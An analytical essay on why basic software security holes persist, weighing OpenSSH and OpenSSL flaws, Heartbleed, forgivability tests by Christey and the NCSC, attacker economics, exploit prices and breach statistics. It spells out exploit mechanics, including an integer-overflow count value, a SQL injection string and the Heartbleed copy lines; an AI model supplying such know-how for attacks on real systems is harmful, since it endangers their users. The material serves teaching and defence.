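OpenSSH's main flaw was in challenge-response login, where the server asks the user some questions and the client sends back a count of its answers, followed by the answers. Slightly simplified, the server's code was:

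```
nresp = packet_get_int();
response = xmalloc(nresp * sizeof(char*));
for (i = 0; i < nresp; i++)
    /* store answer i */
```

The second line reserves memory for nresp pointers, which take four bytes each on a 32-bit machine. If a result reaches 2³², the machine keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2³². If an attacker sets nresp to 2³⁰ + 1 (1,073,741,825), the multiplication should give 2³² + 4, but the machine gets 4. The program therefore reserves room for one pointer and then tries to store more than a billion. Programmers call the multiplication error an integer overflow, and here it leads to a buffer overflow.

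OpenSSH had a second flaw, in a related login method. CERT/CC (2002), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security problems, described it as a buffer overflow involving the same count. Nobody knew at the time whether an attacker could exploit it.

| Program | Flaw | Was it a plain buffer overflow? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | Oversized key from an SSL2 client | Yes |
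| OpenSSL | Oversized session ID from a server | Yes |
| OpenSSL | Oversized key, test versions only | Yes |
| OpenSSL | Number buffers too small on 64-bit machines | Yes, though from an outdated assumption |
| OpenSSL | Invalid encodings confuse the parser | Not described as one |
| OpenSSH | Wrong size calculated from the answer count | Only indirectly |
| OpenSSH | Unchecked answer count in a related login method | Yes |

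Dai was right about most of the list, but the OpenSSH flaw that had a working exploit was subtler than "plain old" suggests. OpenSSH's developers cited "the subtlety of the problem" to explain why they had at first kept the details secret. They had not told users which feature to switch off, because that would have pointed attackers to about 500 of the program's 27,000 lines. After they published the fix, somebody posted an attack program within a day. So the flaw was hard to find but easy to exploit once someone knew where it was. It was also easy to repair, with two added lines that reject any count above 100.

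Other specialists made the same complaint that summer. In August 2002 Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, gave the opening talk at the USENIX Security conference. Aggarwal, Christodorescu and colleagues (2002), in *11th USENIX Security Symposium*, report that Steven Bellovin, a security researcher at AT&T, remarked afterwards that most current problems were things like buffer overruns and had little to do with cryptography. Diffie replied, "The fact that we can't implement things right is our Achilles' heel."

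Bellovin had already written about this in *Computer Security*, a column for *Communications of the ACM* that calls buggy software the oldest unsolved problem in computer science. The column lists several supposed cures, including high-level languages, formal methods and code reviews, and judges that none has succeeded. Bellovin argued that people cannot have secure systems until they can build correct ones, and that they "probably never will" know how to do so. This claim is stronger than Dai's, and a list of overflows is not enough to support it.

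### Christey's test for an unforgivable mistake

Christey (2007), in *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*, proposed five tests for telling a simple hole from a difficult one, which neither Dai nor Bellovin said how to do. Christey worked at MITRE, a non-profit that runs a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and drew on more than 25,000 of its entries.

1. Precedence: many other developers have made the same mistake, including well-known companies.
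2. Documentation: plenty of books and articles explain it.
3. Obviousness: anyone who considers possible attacks will see it at once.
4. Attack simplicity: the most common attack of its kind works, such as a long string of the letter A for a buffer overflow.
5. Found in five: someone could find it within five minutes.

A vulnerability is unforgivable if it meets the first two tests, which are about what the developer should have known, and at least two of the others, which are about what the developer should have tried. Christey's examples include an overlong password that overflows a buffer, a password built permanently into the product, and a website that treats visitors as logged in if their browser sends "authenticated=1".

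OpenSSL's oversized-key flaw passes the first four tests fairly clearly, so it was unforgivable. The OpenSSH flaw was probably forgivable, at least in 2002. Christey wrote in 2007 that many developers still did not know that integer overflows could be a security problem, so it would be harsh to say that this was well documented in 2002. But Christey's list of likely unforgivable mistakes includes passing an unchecked size to the function that reserves memory. OpenSSH had done more or less that, so the same code would have been much harder to excuse in 2007.

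Christey also described how a product's vulnerabilities usually change as it ages. Obvious mistakes in the most important features come first, then incomplete repairs of those mistakes, then variants that get around the repairs, then common mistakes in rarely used features. If the developers go through the whole program systematically, the common kinds of mistake disappear. People then find rare kinds, and finally ones that may require a new class of attack. In 2007 Christey placed well-known web servers in the last two phases and many internet telephone products in the first two.

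This suggests that Dai and Newstrom may each have been right about different software. Unforeseen attacks become the main worry only after developers have removed the basic defects. It also means some developers do remove these defects.

OpenSSL has not entirely done so. In January 2026 its developers fixed a flaw in code that reads encrypted messages of the kind used for secure email. As Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [27th January 2026]* explains, the code copied a value from the message into a fixed-size buffer without checking the value's length. This happened before the code checked that the message was genuine, so an attacker needed no key. The flaw was absent from two older versions that OpenSSL still supports. Another overflow in the same batch was in a feature that the older versions lack, so somebody must have written that one long after 2002.

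The same happened with format strings. C's standard printing functions take a template in which codes starting with a percent sign mark where values go. If a program uses a stranger's text as the template, the stranger can include codes that make the program read or write memory it should not. Christey said that this mistake was rare in 2001 and well known by 2007. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, reports one in OpenSSL that affected only recent versions. An attacker could use it to crash a program, but not reliably to take control of it. These flaws are in less prominent features than the ones of 2002, which fits Christey's fourth phase, but programmers are still adding the kinds of mistakes their predecessors knew about.

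### The NCSC's method

Christey asked how easily a developer could have noticed a mistake, while the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asks how easily the developer could have prevented it. The NCSC's *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities*, published in January 2025, starts from a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses and picks out eleven general remedies, or mitigations. It scores each one from 1 (easy or cheap) to 3 (hard or expensive) on cost, how widely people know and understand it, and technical feasibility. A total of 3 or 4 counts as easy, 5 or 6 as medium, and 7 to 9 as hard.

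| Mitigation | Cost | Knowledge | Feasibility | Total | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Easy |
| Reducing the attack surface | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Medium |
| Libraries or frameworks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Medium |
| Secure architecture and design | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | Hard |
| Choice of language | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | Hard |

Input validation means checking data before using it. Reducing the attack surface means removing features or code that an attacker could reach. A vulnerability with an easy mitigation is unforgivable.

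The NCSC's worked example is an SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send requests to a database. Suppose a website looks up a user by inserting whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '...'
```

If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes `name = '' OR '1'='1'`. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every user. The visitor's text was meant to be data, but the database has treated part of it as instructions.

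In the NCSC's example, the vendor's repair made three changes. It replaced the code that pieced the request together with a safer SQL library (libraries, 6), removed a function (attack surface, 5) and set some variables to an empty value before using them (input validation, 3). One of the three is easy, so the NCSC calls the vulnerability unforgivable, even though it was difficult to find. The verdict depends on classing the third change as input validation, which is doubtful because giving a variable an initial value is not really checking input. If that change had counted as "secure programming", which the NCSC scores at 6, none of the changes would have been easy and the vulnerability would have been forgivable.

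The NCSC lists input validation (3), libraries or frameworks (6) and choice of language (8) as mitigations for writing outside a buffer. Under the rule in the SQL example, one easy mitigation is enough to make a flaw unforgivable, so input validation alone makes a buffer overflow unforgivable. CISA also judged buffer overflows unforgivable. But someone who considers a memory-safe language the proper remedy would conclude from the same scores that they are forgivable.

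The two scores apply to different jobs. Checking one length is easy, and one such check would have stopped the oversized key in 2002. Making sure that no check is missing anywhere in a large program is hard. If a program needs 10,000 such checks and its programmers forget one in a thousand, they will leave ten holes on average. If the slips are independent, the chance that they leave none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A memory-safe language does this second job, which is why it is worth considering at a score of 8. So any particular overflow may be basic even though avoiding all overflows is a considerable achievement. Dai's puzzle about why people cannot keep out "even the simplest holes" comes partly from confusing the two jobs.

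The scores are rough. The NCSC says they assume a new product, but it gives language choice a 3 for feasibility partly because converting old programs such as the Chrome browser would take so long. Even with a 1 for feasibility, the total would be 6, which is medium, not easy. The method also produces some odd results. The only mitigation listed for a built-in password is secure architecture and design, which scores 7, so a mistake on Christey's list of unforgivable ones is classed as forgivable.

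### Candidates for "something more fundamental"

Dai did not say what the more fundamental cause might be. Leitl replied the same night that the number of errors depends on the programmers' skill, the language, how many people read the code critically, and how old the code is. Later writers have mostly expanded on one of these factors.

The simplest idea is that people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate. The NCSC collected four estimates of the number of defects per thousand lines of code: 0.5 in 1986, 0.5 in 2004, 0.76 in 2014 and 1 in 2019. It describes the average as constant over the last 20 years, though the last figure is double the first. The estimates come from different sources, so they may not be comparable, but they don't show an improvement. At these rates, OpenSSH's 27,000 lines would have contained between 14 and 27 defects, though most defects are not vulnerabilities. The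 NCSC also cites a finding that the amount of code in a system doubles every three and a half years on average, so if the defect rate stays the same, the number of defects doubles too.

If this explanation is right, security software should have about as many mistakes per line as other software, and urging programmers to be careful should make little difference. Dai's observation would then be much less surprising. But the explanation doesn't show why one forgotten check gives an attacker control of the whole machine, or why nobody catches the mistake before release.

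The choice of language explains the first of these. C doesn't check lengths unless the programmer writes the check. The computer scientists Richard Lipton and Ken Regan, in *Is Computer Security Possible?* (2017), discuss a leak at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. A program moved through a buffer one position at a time and stopped when its position was equal to the end. If the buffer ends at position 100, such a program stops when it reaches 100, but if it has somehow got to 101, it continues to 102, 103 and so on. Cloudflare's program got past the end and continued into other people's private data. Testing for "greater than or equal" would have prevented the leak. Lipton and Regan ask why security depends so much on such low-level code, and imagine a world where a lazy programmer gets the safer option by default.

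This explanation predicts that the same programmers will produce fewer holes if someone changes the defaults. Some evidence comes from Microsoft, which banned strcpy, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits, along with similar functions. The NCSC credits the ban with a 41% reduction in vulnerabilities between Windows XP and its successor, Vista. Microsoft changed many other things between the two versions, so the ban may not account for the whole reduction. The explanation also predicts that mistakes unrelated to memory will remain after a change of programming language.

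A login flaw that OpenSSH's developers worked around in November 2026 is one of those. *OpenSSH Rushes Patches for 'SSHole' Authentication Bypass* (Arghire, 2026) reports that some accounts on certain Linux systems accepted any password between 257 and 1,024 characters long. An overlong password is the first item on Christey's list of attacks to try, but this flaw did not involve a buffer overflow.

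The website *sshole* traces how it happened. Unix systems store a scrambled form of each user's password, and since 1980 a star in its place has meant that no password will work. In 2012 the developers of musl, a library of basic functions that some Linux systems use, changed what its password-scrambling function returned on failure. Many programs crashed on the old result, so the function now returned a star, which was supposed to match nothing. If its input already began with a star, it returned an x, so the developers had seen the danger of comparing two stars. Three weeks later they made the function reject passwords over 256 bytes, because scrambling a very long one could keep a server busy. When a visitor entered a password over that limit, OpenSSH's login program compared the star that meant "failed" with the star that meant "no password works", found them equal, and let the visitor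 in.

In a Linux blog post, *OpenSSH SSHole (CVE-2026-123158)*, RodHat (2026) traces the flaw to a third change, which OpenSSH made in 2016 to stop attackers from learning which usernames were real. Newstrom had described this kind of leak as trivial to block once someone noticed it. OpenSSH's *Release Notes* (2026) place the root cause outside OpenSSH itself.

Each change was reasonable by itself, and the people who made them worked on different projects. This is good evidence for a third explanation, complexity. Schneier (1999), a cryptographer and security writer, argued in *Why Computers Are Insecure* that systems become more complex, and so less secure, faster than anyone can fix them. He also thought that ordinary testing could never find a security flaw, because it checks what a product does and not what it prevents. That is too strong, since a tester who typed a 300-character password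 into one of the affected systems would have found the login flaw. If complexity is the main cause, flaws should cluster where separately written parts meet, and small programs that rarely change should be fairly safe. This fits the login flaw much better than OpenSSL's oversized-key flaw, which came from a missing check in one place.

The fourth explanation is economic. Suppose two companies sell similar programs, and one spends an extra $10 a copy on security reviews. Buyers can compare prices and features, but they cannot see how many holes each program has, so they have no reason to pay the extra $10. The careful company must lose money or stop doing the reviews. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the market for used cars. Christey thought that consumers generally lack the skills and resources to judge a product's security, and suggested a label like the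 nutrition label on food. Schneier complained that companies ship products with little or no security testing, which is what one would expect in such a market. If this is the main cause, security should improve when buyers can see it or when sellers have to pay for the damage that security holes cause.

OpenSSH and OpenSSL did not have to win over paying customers in this way, and anyone could read their code. Diffie had said in San Francisco that "open" means "you can look at it and satisfy yourself". But reading code carefully is expensive, and every company that used OpenSSL could wait for another to pay for it. In 2002 a military research agency paid, and the reviewers found four overflows. So the economic explanation can be adapted to free software, where the problem is that nobody wants to pay for a review that benefits everyone.

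These explanations are compatible. As a rough approximation,

holes = lines of code × mistakes per line × share of mistakes that open a hole × share that nobody catches.

Human error sets the number of mistakes per thousand lines, the language strongly affects how many of those mistakes open a hole, and the market affects how many holes escape notice. Complexity adds lines and probably worsens the other numbers too. Suppose a program has 27,000 lines, with 10 mistakes per thousand lines. If one mistake in ten opens a hole and one hole in ten escapes notice, the program ships with 2.7 holes. These numbers are invented, but multiplying them shows how competent people can leave simple holes without being bad at any one thing. Reducing any one of the numbers to zero for some kind of defect would eliminate that kind, however often programmers slip. Ordinary error rates and a language that lets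 small mistakes become holes seem to best explain how the overflows of 2002 got in, and a shortage of paid reviewers seems to best explain why they stayed.

### Neglect or inability?

One might object to Dai that when an error persists for thirty years, this shows only that people have not tried hard enough to prevent it, not that they are unable to. People often fail to do things they are able to do, such as flossing their teeth.

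The history of both programs gives the objection considerable support. OpenSSH's developers spent a week checking their code after the flaw became known in June 2002. LWN's *Privilege escalation vulnerability in OpenSSH 2.9.9 through 3.3* (2002) reports that they made many other fixes and believed some were likely to be important for security. They could have done that review a year earlier. If neglect is the problem, making review easier should also turn up a backlog of old mistakes. SecurityWeek's *High-Severity Remote Code Execution Vulnerability Patched in OpenSSL* reports that the security firm Aisle used an autonomous analyser to find all twelve flaws that OpenSSL fixed in January 2026, some of which were in every version that OpenSSL still supported.

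Neglect does not explain all of these defects. Cloudflare's engineers had spent hours checking their new code for security problems before the leak, but the mistake was in an older piece of software that they were replacing. OpenSSH's developers had a reputation to protect and had repaired a serious race condition, a flaw that depends on the exact timing of events, in 2006. They later undid the repair, and Intruder's *CVE-2024-6387* (2024) records that the flaw was back in the program by 2024. These cases suggest that more effort of the same kind would leave some simple holes in place, though they don't show that developers are unable to prevent them.

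The objection therefore defeats the strongest reading of Dai's argument. A basic defect by definition has a documented fix, so no number of basic defects can show that a secure program is impossible, or that nobody could prove one secure. They are evidence only of what people do in practice. On that question Dai has a better case than Newstrom, because a company that neglects to check a length today will probably neglect it in the future unless checking gets cheaper or somebody makes the company pay for the damage.

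## The view that security is a matter of degree

Dai and Newstrom both wrote as if people either achieve security or fail to, but others in the 2002 thread disagreed. Leitl, who called security a continuum, told Dai not to be disturbed by the holes in OpenSSH and OpenSSL, because developers typically fix such holes within a day or so of their announcement. Leitl thought some software was pretty good and most of it awful, a difference we would miss if we called every program insecure.

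Bradbury compared secure software to an immune system, which sometimes fails and which natural selection presumably improves. That improvement comes from the deaths of animals whose defences failed. Bradbury hoped, at best, for systems that become more secure over time.

Bradbury also mentioned a recent note by Sandberg on layered defences, probably one from a discussion of terrorism the month before. Sandberg assumed that a defence that fails with probability P costs at least 1/P. Ten layers that each fail one time in ten then cost 10 × 10 = 100 units, and all ten fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A single defence that good would cost ten billion units. The saving depends on the layers failing independently. If one attack in a thousand gets through every layer, perhaps because an administrator with all the keys takes a bribe, adding layers can't bring the risk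 below one in a thousand. Newstrom also favoured layers, because each would resist different unknown attacks. So someone can doubt that any system is provably secure and still think some systems are much safer than others.

Crocker (2002) proposed reducing our need for security. Businesses and governments often rely on data reaching only the people they intend, but Crocker thought it safer to assume that data will always leak and to arrange life so that we thrive anyway. Crocker argued that if we aren't sure something is possible, "we should make damned sure it's unnecessary". When Dai objected that an intruder might change an uploaded mind's goals, Crocker granted that control is a "stickier issue" than leakage. Crocker offered no guarantees, but thought control easier to protect because hardware can require someone to be in a certain place or hold a certain object.

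Banks already follow Crocker's advice to some extent. Herley (2016) explains in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that they can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. A thief with a stolen password therefore needs a "money mule", who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a payment that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits these thefts more than the supply of passwords does.

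### Security as a price

Leitl did not say what the continuum measures, but one common answer is money. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed rating a system by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers already rated encryption this way. If nobody can break a system for less than $1,000, one might call it strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, provided the thief can't spread the $1,000 over ten or more thefts.

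Since this is the *lowest* cost, blocking one way in may achieve little. If a burglar can pick a lock for $50 or bribe the cleaner for $60, a perfect lock adds only $10 to the cost of the burglary.

Herley works out the attacker's accounts in more detail. An attacker who wants money needs

E{G} − C > 0,

where E{G} is the average gain over all attempts, including failures, and C includes the cost of finding victims and turning access into cash. Most people escape because nobody would profit from attacking them. Even if there were two million attackers, two billion internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one. The attacks that reach everybody are the ones that scale, meaning that doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost.

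Suppose an attacker is considering stealing from the customers of an online bank. Developing the exploit costs F and trying it on one customer costs c. Each attempt succeeds with probability p and then brings in G. With N customers to attack,

expected profit = N(pG − c) − F.

Let F be $1,000,000, c be $1, p be 1%, G be $200 and N be 100,000. Each attempt brings in $2 on average and costs $1, so the 100,000 attempts earn a net $100,000, far less than the $1,000,000 it cost to develop the exploit. The table shows this case and three variations.

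| Situation | F | N | pG | c | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $1,000,000 | 100,000 | $2.00 | $1 | −$900,000 |
| Exploit becomes cheaper | $50,000 | 100,000 | $2.00 | $1 | +$50,000 |
| Bank gains customers | $1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | $2.00 | $1 | +$1,000,000 |
| Cheaper exploit, but bank reverses three thefts in four | $50,000 | 100,000 | $0.50 | $1 | −$100,000 |

In the second row, the bank's software has the same vulnerabilities as before, but it is no longer secure against thieves. The third row is similar, except that the bank's own success has made it worth attacking. In the last row, the bank has taken Crocker's advice. Each attempt now loses the thief 50 cents on average, so the attack would not pay even if the exploit were free. Reducing what a thief can gain can therefore be a more reliable defence than making exploits expensive, at least until somebody finds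 a way to make each attempt cheaper as well.

Real attackers seem to care about F. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted that because exploits are expensive to develop, mass attackers would mostly use one vulnerability per version of a program, prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. A large set of recorded attacks supported these predictions. Weighing costs against gains is much less useful for predicting what spies or vandals will do, because their gains are hard to put in dollars.

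### The rising price of a jailbreak

In *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, Böhme gives the example of a phone maker whose customers want to jailbreak their phones, that is, remove the maker's restrictions. The first jailbreak appears within two weeks. The maker patches it, and another appears some months later. This continues for two decades, during which the maker invents defences that the rest of the industry adopts. Jailbreaking has become harder, even though the maker has failed every time by a yes-or-no standard. A few years ago, a jailbreaker only needed to be able to read and write the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, but now that is only the start of a year's work.

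Market prices suggest something similar for attacks on iPhones. SecurityWeek reported that Crowdfense, a broker that buys exploits for resale, seemed to offer up to $3 million for phone exploits, and 9to5Mac later reported a new Crowdfense list offering $5 to $7 million for iPhone zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to those who could fix them). These prices are an imperfect measure of difficulty. The head of a rival broker said that the older public lists were out of date, and prices also rise when governments want more exploits. Still, SecurityWeek gave better defences as one reason for the high prices, since a single vulnerability now rarely gets an attacker far.

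Apple (2025) doubled its top reward to $2 million, for a chain of exploits that can do what commercial spyware does. According to Apple, such chains cost millions of dollars to develop, and spyware makers use them against very few people. Apple expected its newest defences to make these chains drastically more expensive to develop, but also expected the most advanced attackers to adapt.

The price of an attack can also fall suddenly. In March 2026 somebody posted DarkSword, a kit for breaking into iPhones, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Android Authority's *A severe iPhone exploit is now public, and anyone can use it* (2026) listed phones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7 as vulnerable and reported that an attacker needed no special knowledge of iOS. Allan Liska of the security firm Recorded Future told CyberScoop that iPhone attacks had been so expensive that mostly nation-states carried them out.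 Phones that had not been updated were unchanged, but many more people could now afford to break into them. AI tools that make flaws cheaper to find can have the same effect on many systems at once.

### Hardening by counterexample

If security is a price, developers need a way to keep raising it. Böhme recommends a procedure that he calls counterexample-guided hardening:

1. Take an attack that succeeded, or a flaw that the existing tools missed.
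2. Find the specific reason why they missed it.
3. Change them so that they catch the most general version of that attack.
4. Repeat until nobody can find another counterexample at reasonable cost.

If no attacks arrive, the developers can attract some with a bug bounty, a reward for reporting flaws. Böhme contrasts this with the usual practice of inventing a new technique for each new kind of vulnerability, which leaves the old tools as weak as before.

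One company went through these steps in 2014, after researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL. A client could send the server a short message, claim that it was long and ask for it back. The server copied as many bytes as the client had claimed, so it also sent whatever lay next to the message in memory. The essential lines were:

```
n2s(p, payload);
memcpy(bp, pl, payload);
```

The first reads the claimed length, `payload`, from the message. The second copies that many bytes into the reply.

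Coverity, a commercial tool that looks for mistakes in source code without running it, had missed this. Black Duck's *Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis* reports that the company's engineers first tried other settings, which made no difference, and then looked for the reason. Coverity marks data from outside as "tainted" and raises an alarm if tainted data reaches a dangerous place, such as the length in a copying instruction. Here the route from the network to `payload` was so convoluted that the tool could not follow it, and even the engineers had trouble.

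But they noticed that `n2s` swaps the order of two bytes. Programs often do this to numbers they have just received over a network, because computers may store bytes in a different order from the one in which they send them. Programs seldom swap bytes for any other reason. The engineers added a rule that treats a number as tainted if the program has swapped and recombined its bytes. With this rule, Coverity found Heartbleed. The rule also applies to any other program that swaps bytes, so it is general, as Böhme's third step requires.

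The rule also flagged a few other places in OpenSSL. The engineers hoped these were false alarms and planned to try the rule on more than 60 million lines of other code. In *A New Development for Coverity and Heartbleed*, the computer scientist John Regehr explains that anyone can write a tool that catches Heartbleed by flagging every line, so the hard part is catching it without raising too many false alarms. He also notes that programmers can write a byte swap in ways the tool may not recognise, and that it is unclear which checks should count as making a number safe again. A length that arrives as decimal text involves no byte swap, so the rule could still miss another version of the same mistake.

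A reader commented under Regehr's post that people at Microsoft had known the trick for over 15 years. If so, Coverity's engineers needed a famous disaster to discover what other specialists already knew. Hardening by counterexample would work faster if companies shared more counterexamples.

Böhme hopes that defences will converge on a point where nobody can find another counterexample at reasonable cost. That may take a long time. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports serious vulnerabilities in mature projects that had been fuzzed (run on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs) for years. What counts as a reasonable cost also changes, so a program can reach this point and later fall short of it even if its code stays the same.

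Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) argue mathematically, in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, that learning from attacks can work well. They model a system as a network of links that an attacker can follow. The defender divides a budget B among the links, and spending more on a link makes it more expensive for the attacker to use. At the start, the defender knows neither the links nor what the attacker wants. After each attack, the defender shifts some of the budget towards the links the attacker used.

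Barth and colleagues compare this defender with one who knows the whole network in advance and picks the best fixed division of the budget. If there are n links, and a unit of budget on any link costs its user one unit, then over T attacks the learner gives away at most

B√(log n / 2T) + B(log n + 1)/T

more profit per attack on average. With 100 links, this limit is slightly more than the entire budget after 10 attacks, so it promises almost nothing. After 1,000 attacks it is about 5% of the budget. A defender who can't predict attacks can therefore end up nearly as well off as one who planned with full knowledge, which takes some of the force out of Newstrom's worry. But the defender has to be able to move the budget freely and survive the early attacks. The theorem also doesn't show that the best fixed defence is any good.

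### Can anyone measure the cost?

Schechter suggested using rewards to measure how much it costs to break a system. If somebody sells you a working exploit for $10,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the system costs at most $10,000 to break. If you offer $10,000 for every new vulnerability, fix each one and eventually get no more reports, you can claim that the system costs at least $10,000 to break.

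The upper limit is fairly reliable. The lower limit depends on capable people looking and preferring to sell to you over anyone else. Apple's bounty has covered Gatekeeper, the Mac's check on newly installed programs, since 2020, but Apple has never received a report of a complete bypass that needs no action by the user. This is some evidence that such a bypass is expensive. A lack of reports about iPhone exploits would be weaker evidence, because someone who had one might sell it to Crowdfense for more than Apple's basic top reward.

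Counting known flaws does not reliably measure how secure a program is. Böhme points out that a program with many published vulnerabilities may be much more secure than one with none, because perhaps nobody has had a reason to attack the second. He considers reports of successful attacks the only reliable signal of how strong a defence is.

### Herley's objection to claims of improvement

Someone who gives up saying that a measure is necessary for security may say instead that it improves security. Herley argues that this often leaves the original problem in place, since no observation would count against the claim. Suppose people who use the measure fare no better than people who don't. Its defenders can still say any of these:

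- It is a second line of defence. Passengers on ships with lifeboats fare no better than other passengers unless the ship sinks.
- Attackers currently have a cheaper way in, but will need this one later.
- The attack is too rare for the difference to show.

Each of these may be true. Suppose an attack hits one user in a million each year and the measure halves the risk. In a year-long study with a million users in each group, the expected number of victims would be 1 without the measure and 0.5 with it. With 40 million users in each group, the expected numbers would be 40 and 20, which is probably a large enough difference to detect.

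One can avoid the problem by defining security as something testable, for example by calling a password more secure if it withstands more guesses. A cracking program can then test the claim, but the result doesn't show that fewer people will lose their accounts. Security can also be defined as the cost to break a system, but a rise in the price of an iPhone exploit doesn't by itself show that spyware makers break into fewer iPhones.

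As a partial remedy, Herley suggests stating in advance when a measure should make a visible difference. Lifeboats can be tested by what happens to passengers on ships that sink. A new phone defence might be tested by comparing how often a particular spyware kit succeeds against phones with and without the defence. People who treat security as a matter of degree can make claims that evidence could refute, but only if they commit to tests like these.

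### When one failure is too many

Barth and colleagues say that learning from attacks is ill-suited to catastrophic ones, because there is no "next round" in which to use the lesson. Brian Atkins had raised a similar objection to Sandberg's layers in August 2002. Atkins argued that a population attacked with an engineered disease has no backup, whereas the victim of a computer virus may have one. Sandberg replied that no defence is ever perfect, and that even protection against human extinction would not be worthwhile if it made being human intolerable.

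Sandberg is right that degrees of security still matter when a failure is irreversible, but the acceptable risk is much lower. A 1% chance each year of a fraudulent card payment is a nuisance, while a 1% chance each year of an irreversible disaster leaves about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through a century without one.

Experience is also a poor guide to the size of such a risk. Lampson argues in *Computer Security in the Real World* that people judge from experience how little security they can get away with, and choose little because they have seen little damage. This is sensible for small, frequent losses. But ten years without a loss are about 90% likely if the yearly risk is 1%, and 99% likely if it is 0.1%, so a decade of experience barely helps anyone tell which risk they face.

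Owners can get better evidence by paying people to attack a copy of the system, where a successful attack does no harm. The copy has to behave like the original, and the hired attackers have to be as skilled and persistent as the real ones. Apple can come close to this because a researcher's iPhone is much the same as a victim's, but an electricity company has no spare copy of the national grid.

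## Whether real break-ins use new attacks or old mistakes

In 2002 Dai's evidence was two programs and Newstrom's was a single anecdote. Several organisations now list the vulnerabilities that attackers use, and investigators pool records of thousands of break-ins every year. These data support Dai's argument, but the attacks Newstrom worried about are the most likely to be missing from them.

An attack can be old in two senses. It may use a public vulnerability that the victim hasn't patched. Or it may use a vulnerability that only the attacker knows about, but of a kind programmers have known about for decades. For example, an unchecked buffer newly discovered in this year's router is a zero-day, but exploiting it isn't a new kind of attack. Newstrom's argument depends on new kinds of attack, while most published statistics count zero-days, whether or not the kind of defect is new.

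### How break-ins begin

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches. The latest edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) says the edition includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that attackers started 31% of the breaches Verizon studied by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. They started 13% with stolen passwords or other credentials, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren't Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Credentials had come first in every earlier edition of Verizon's report. Vulnerabilities are now the most common way in, so they also started more breaches than phishing,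 which means tricking people with fake messages. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, also sees exploited vulnerabilities more often than stolen credentials or phishing.

The 13% covers only the first recorded step, so an intruder who gets in through a flaw and then uses passwords found inside is counted under vulnerabilities. Passwork, which sells a password manager, points out that attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches. Using a stolen password doesn't require a new kind of attack, so a large part of real intrusion doesn't depend on unforeseeable methods.

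Much of the rest comes from slow patching. Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, reports that organisations had completely fixed about a quarter of the flaws Verizon detected that were on CISA's public list of exploited vulnerabilities. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploitation more on slow patching than on attackers using AI.

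Verizon counts break-ins, which are what victims care about. But its 31% figure doesn't separate break-ins that were possible because somebody ignored a patch for three years from those that used a new method.

### Exploited vulnerabilities by kind

Lists of exploited vulnerabilities describe the flaws in more detail than the victims. CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue when the flaw has an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue and somebody has observed attackers using it. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions between 1 January and 27 November 2026, up from 224 in the same period of 2025. Of the 324, 231 had public catalogue numbers from 2026 and only 42 had numbers from 2023 or earlier. The oldest dated from 2008. Attackers therefore mostly use recently found flaws, but the dates don't show whether the kinds of defect are recent.

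MITRE took the 182 flaws on CISA's list that were published between June 2024 and June 2025 and ranked the underlying kinds of defect by how common and severe they were. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* compares this ranking with the latest general Top 25. The Top 25 draws on 39,080 reported flaws, exploited or not, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025).

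| Kind of defect | What goes wrong | Rank among exploited flaws | Rank among all reported flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS command injection | A stranger's text becomes part of a command to the operating system | 1 | 9 |
| Use after free | The program goes on using memory it has released | 2 | 7 |
| Out-of-bounds write | The program writes outside the memory set aside, as in a buffer overflow | 3 | 5 |
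| Missing authentication | An important function doesn't check who is using it | 4 | 21 |
| Cross-site scripting | A website passes a stranger's script to other visitors' browsers | 10 | 1 |
| SQL injection | A stranger's text becomes part of a database request | Below 10 | 2 |

Attackers seem to prefer flaws that easily give them control of a machine. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* lists 20 cases of OS command injection, 14 of use after free, 12 of out-of-bounds writing and 11 of missing authentication. Missing authentication rises from 21st to 4th, and an attacker who finds it hardly needs an exploit. The top ten kinds account for 104 classifications, and all ten are well known.

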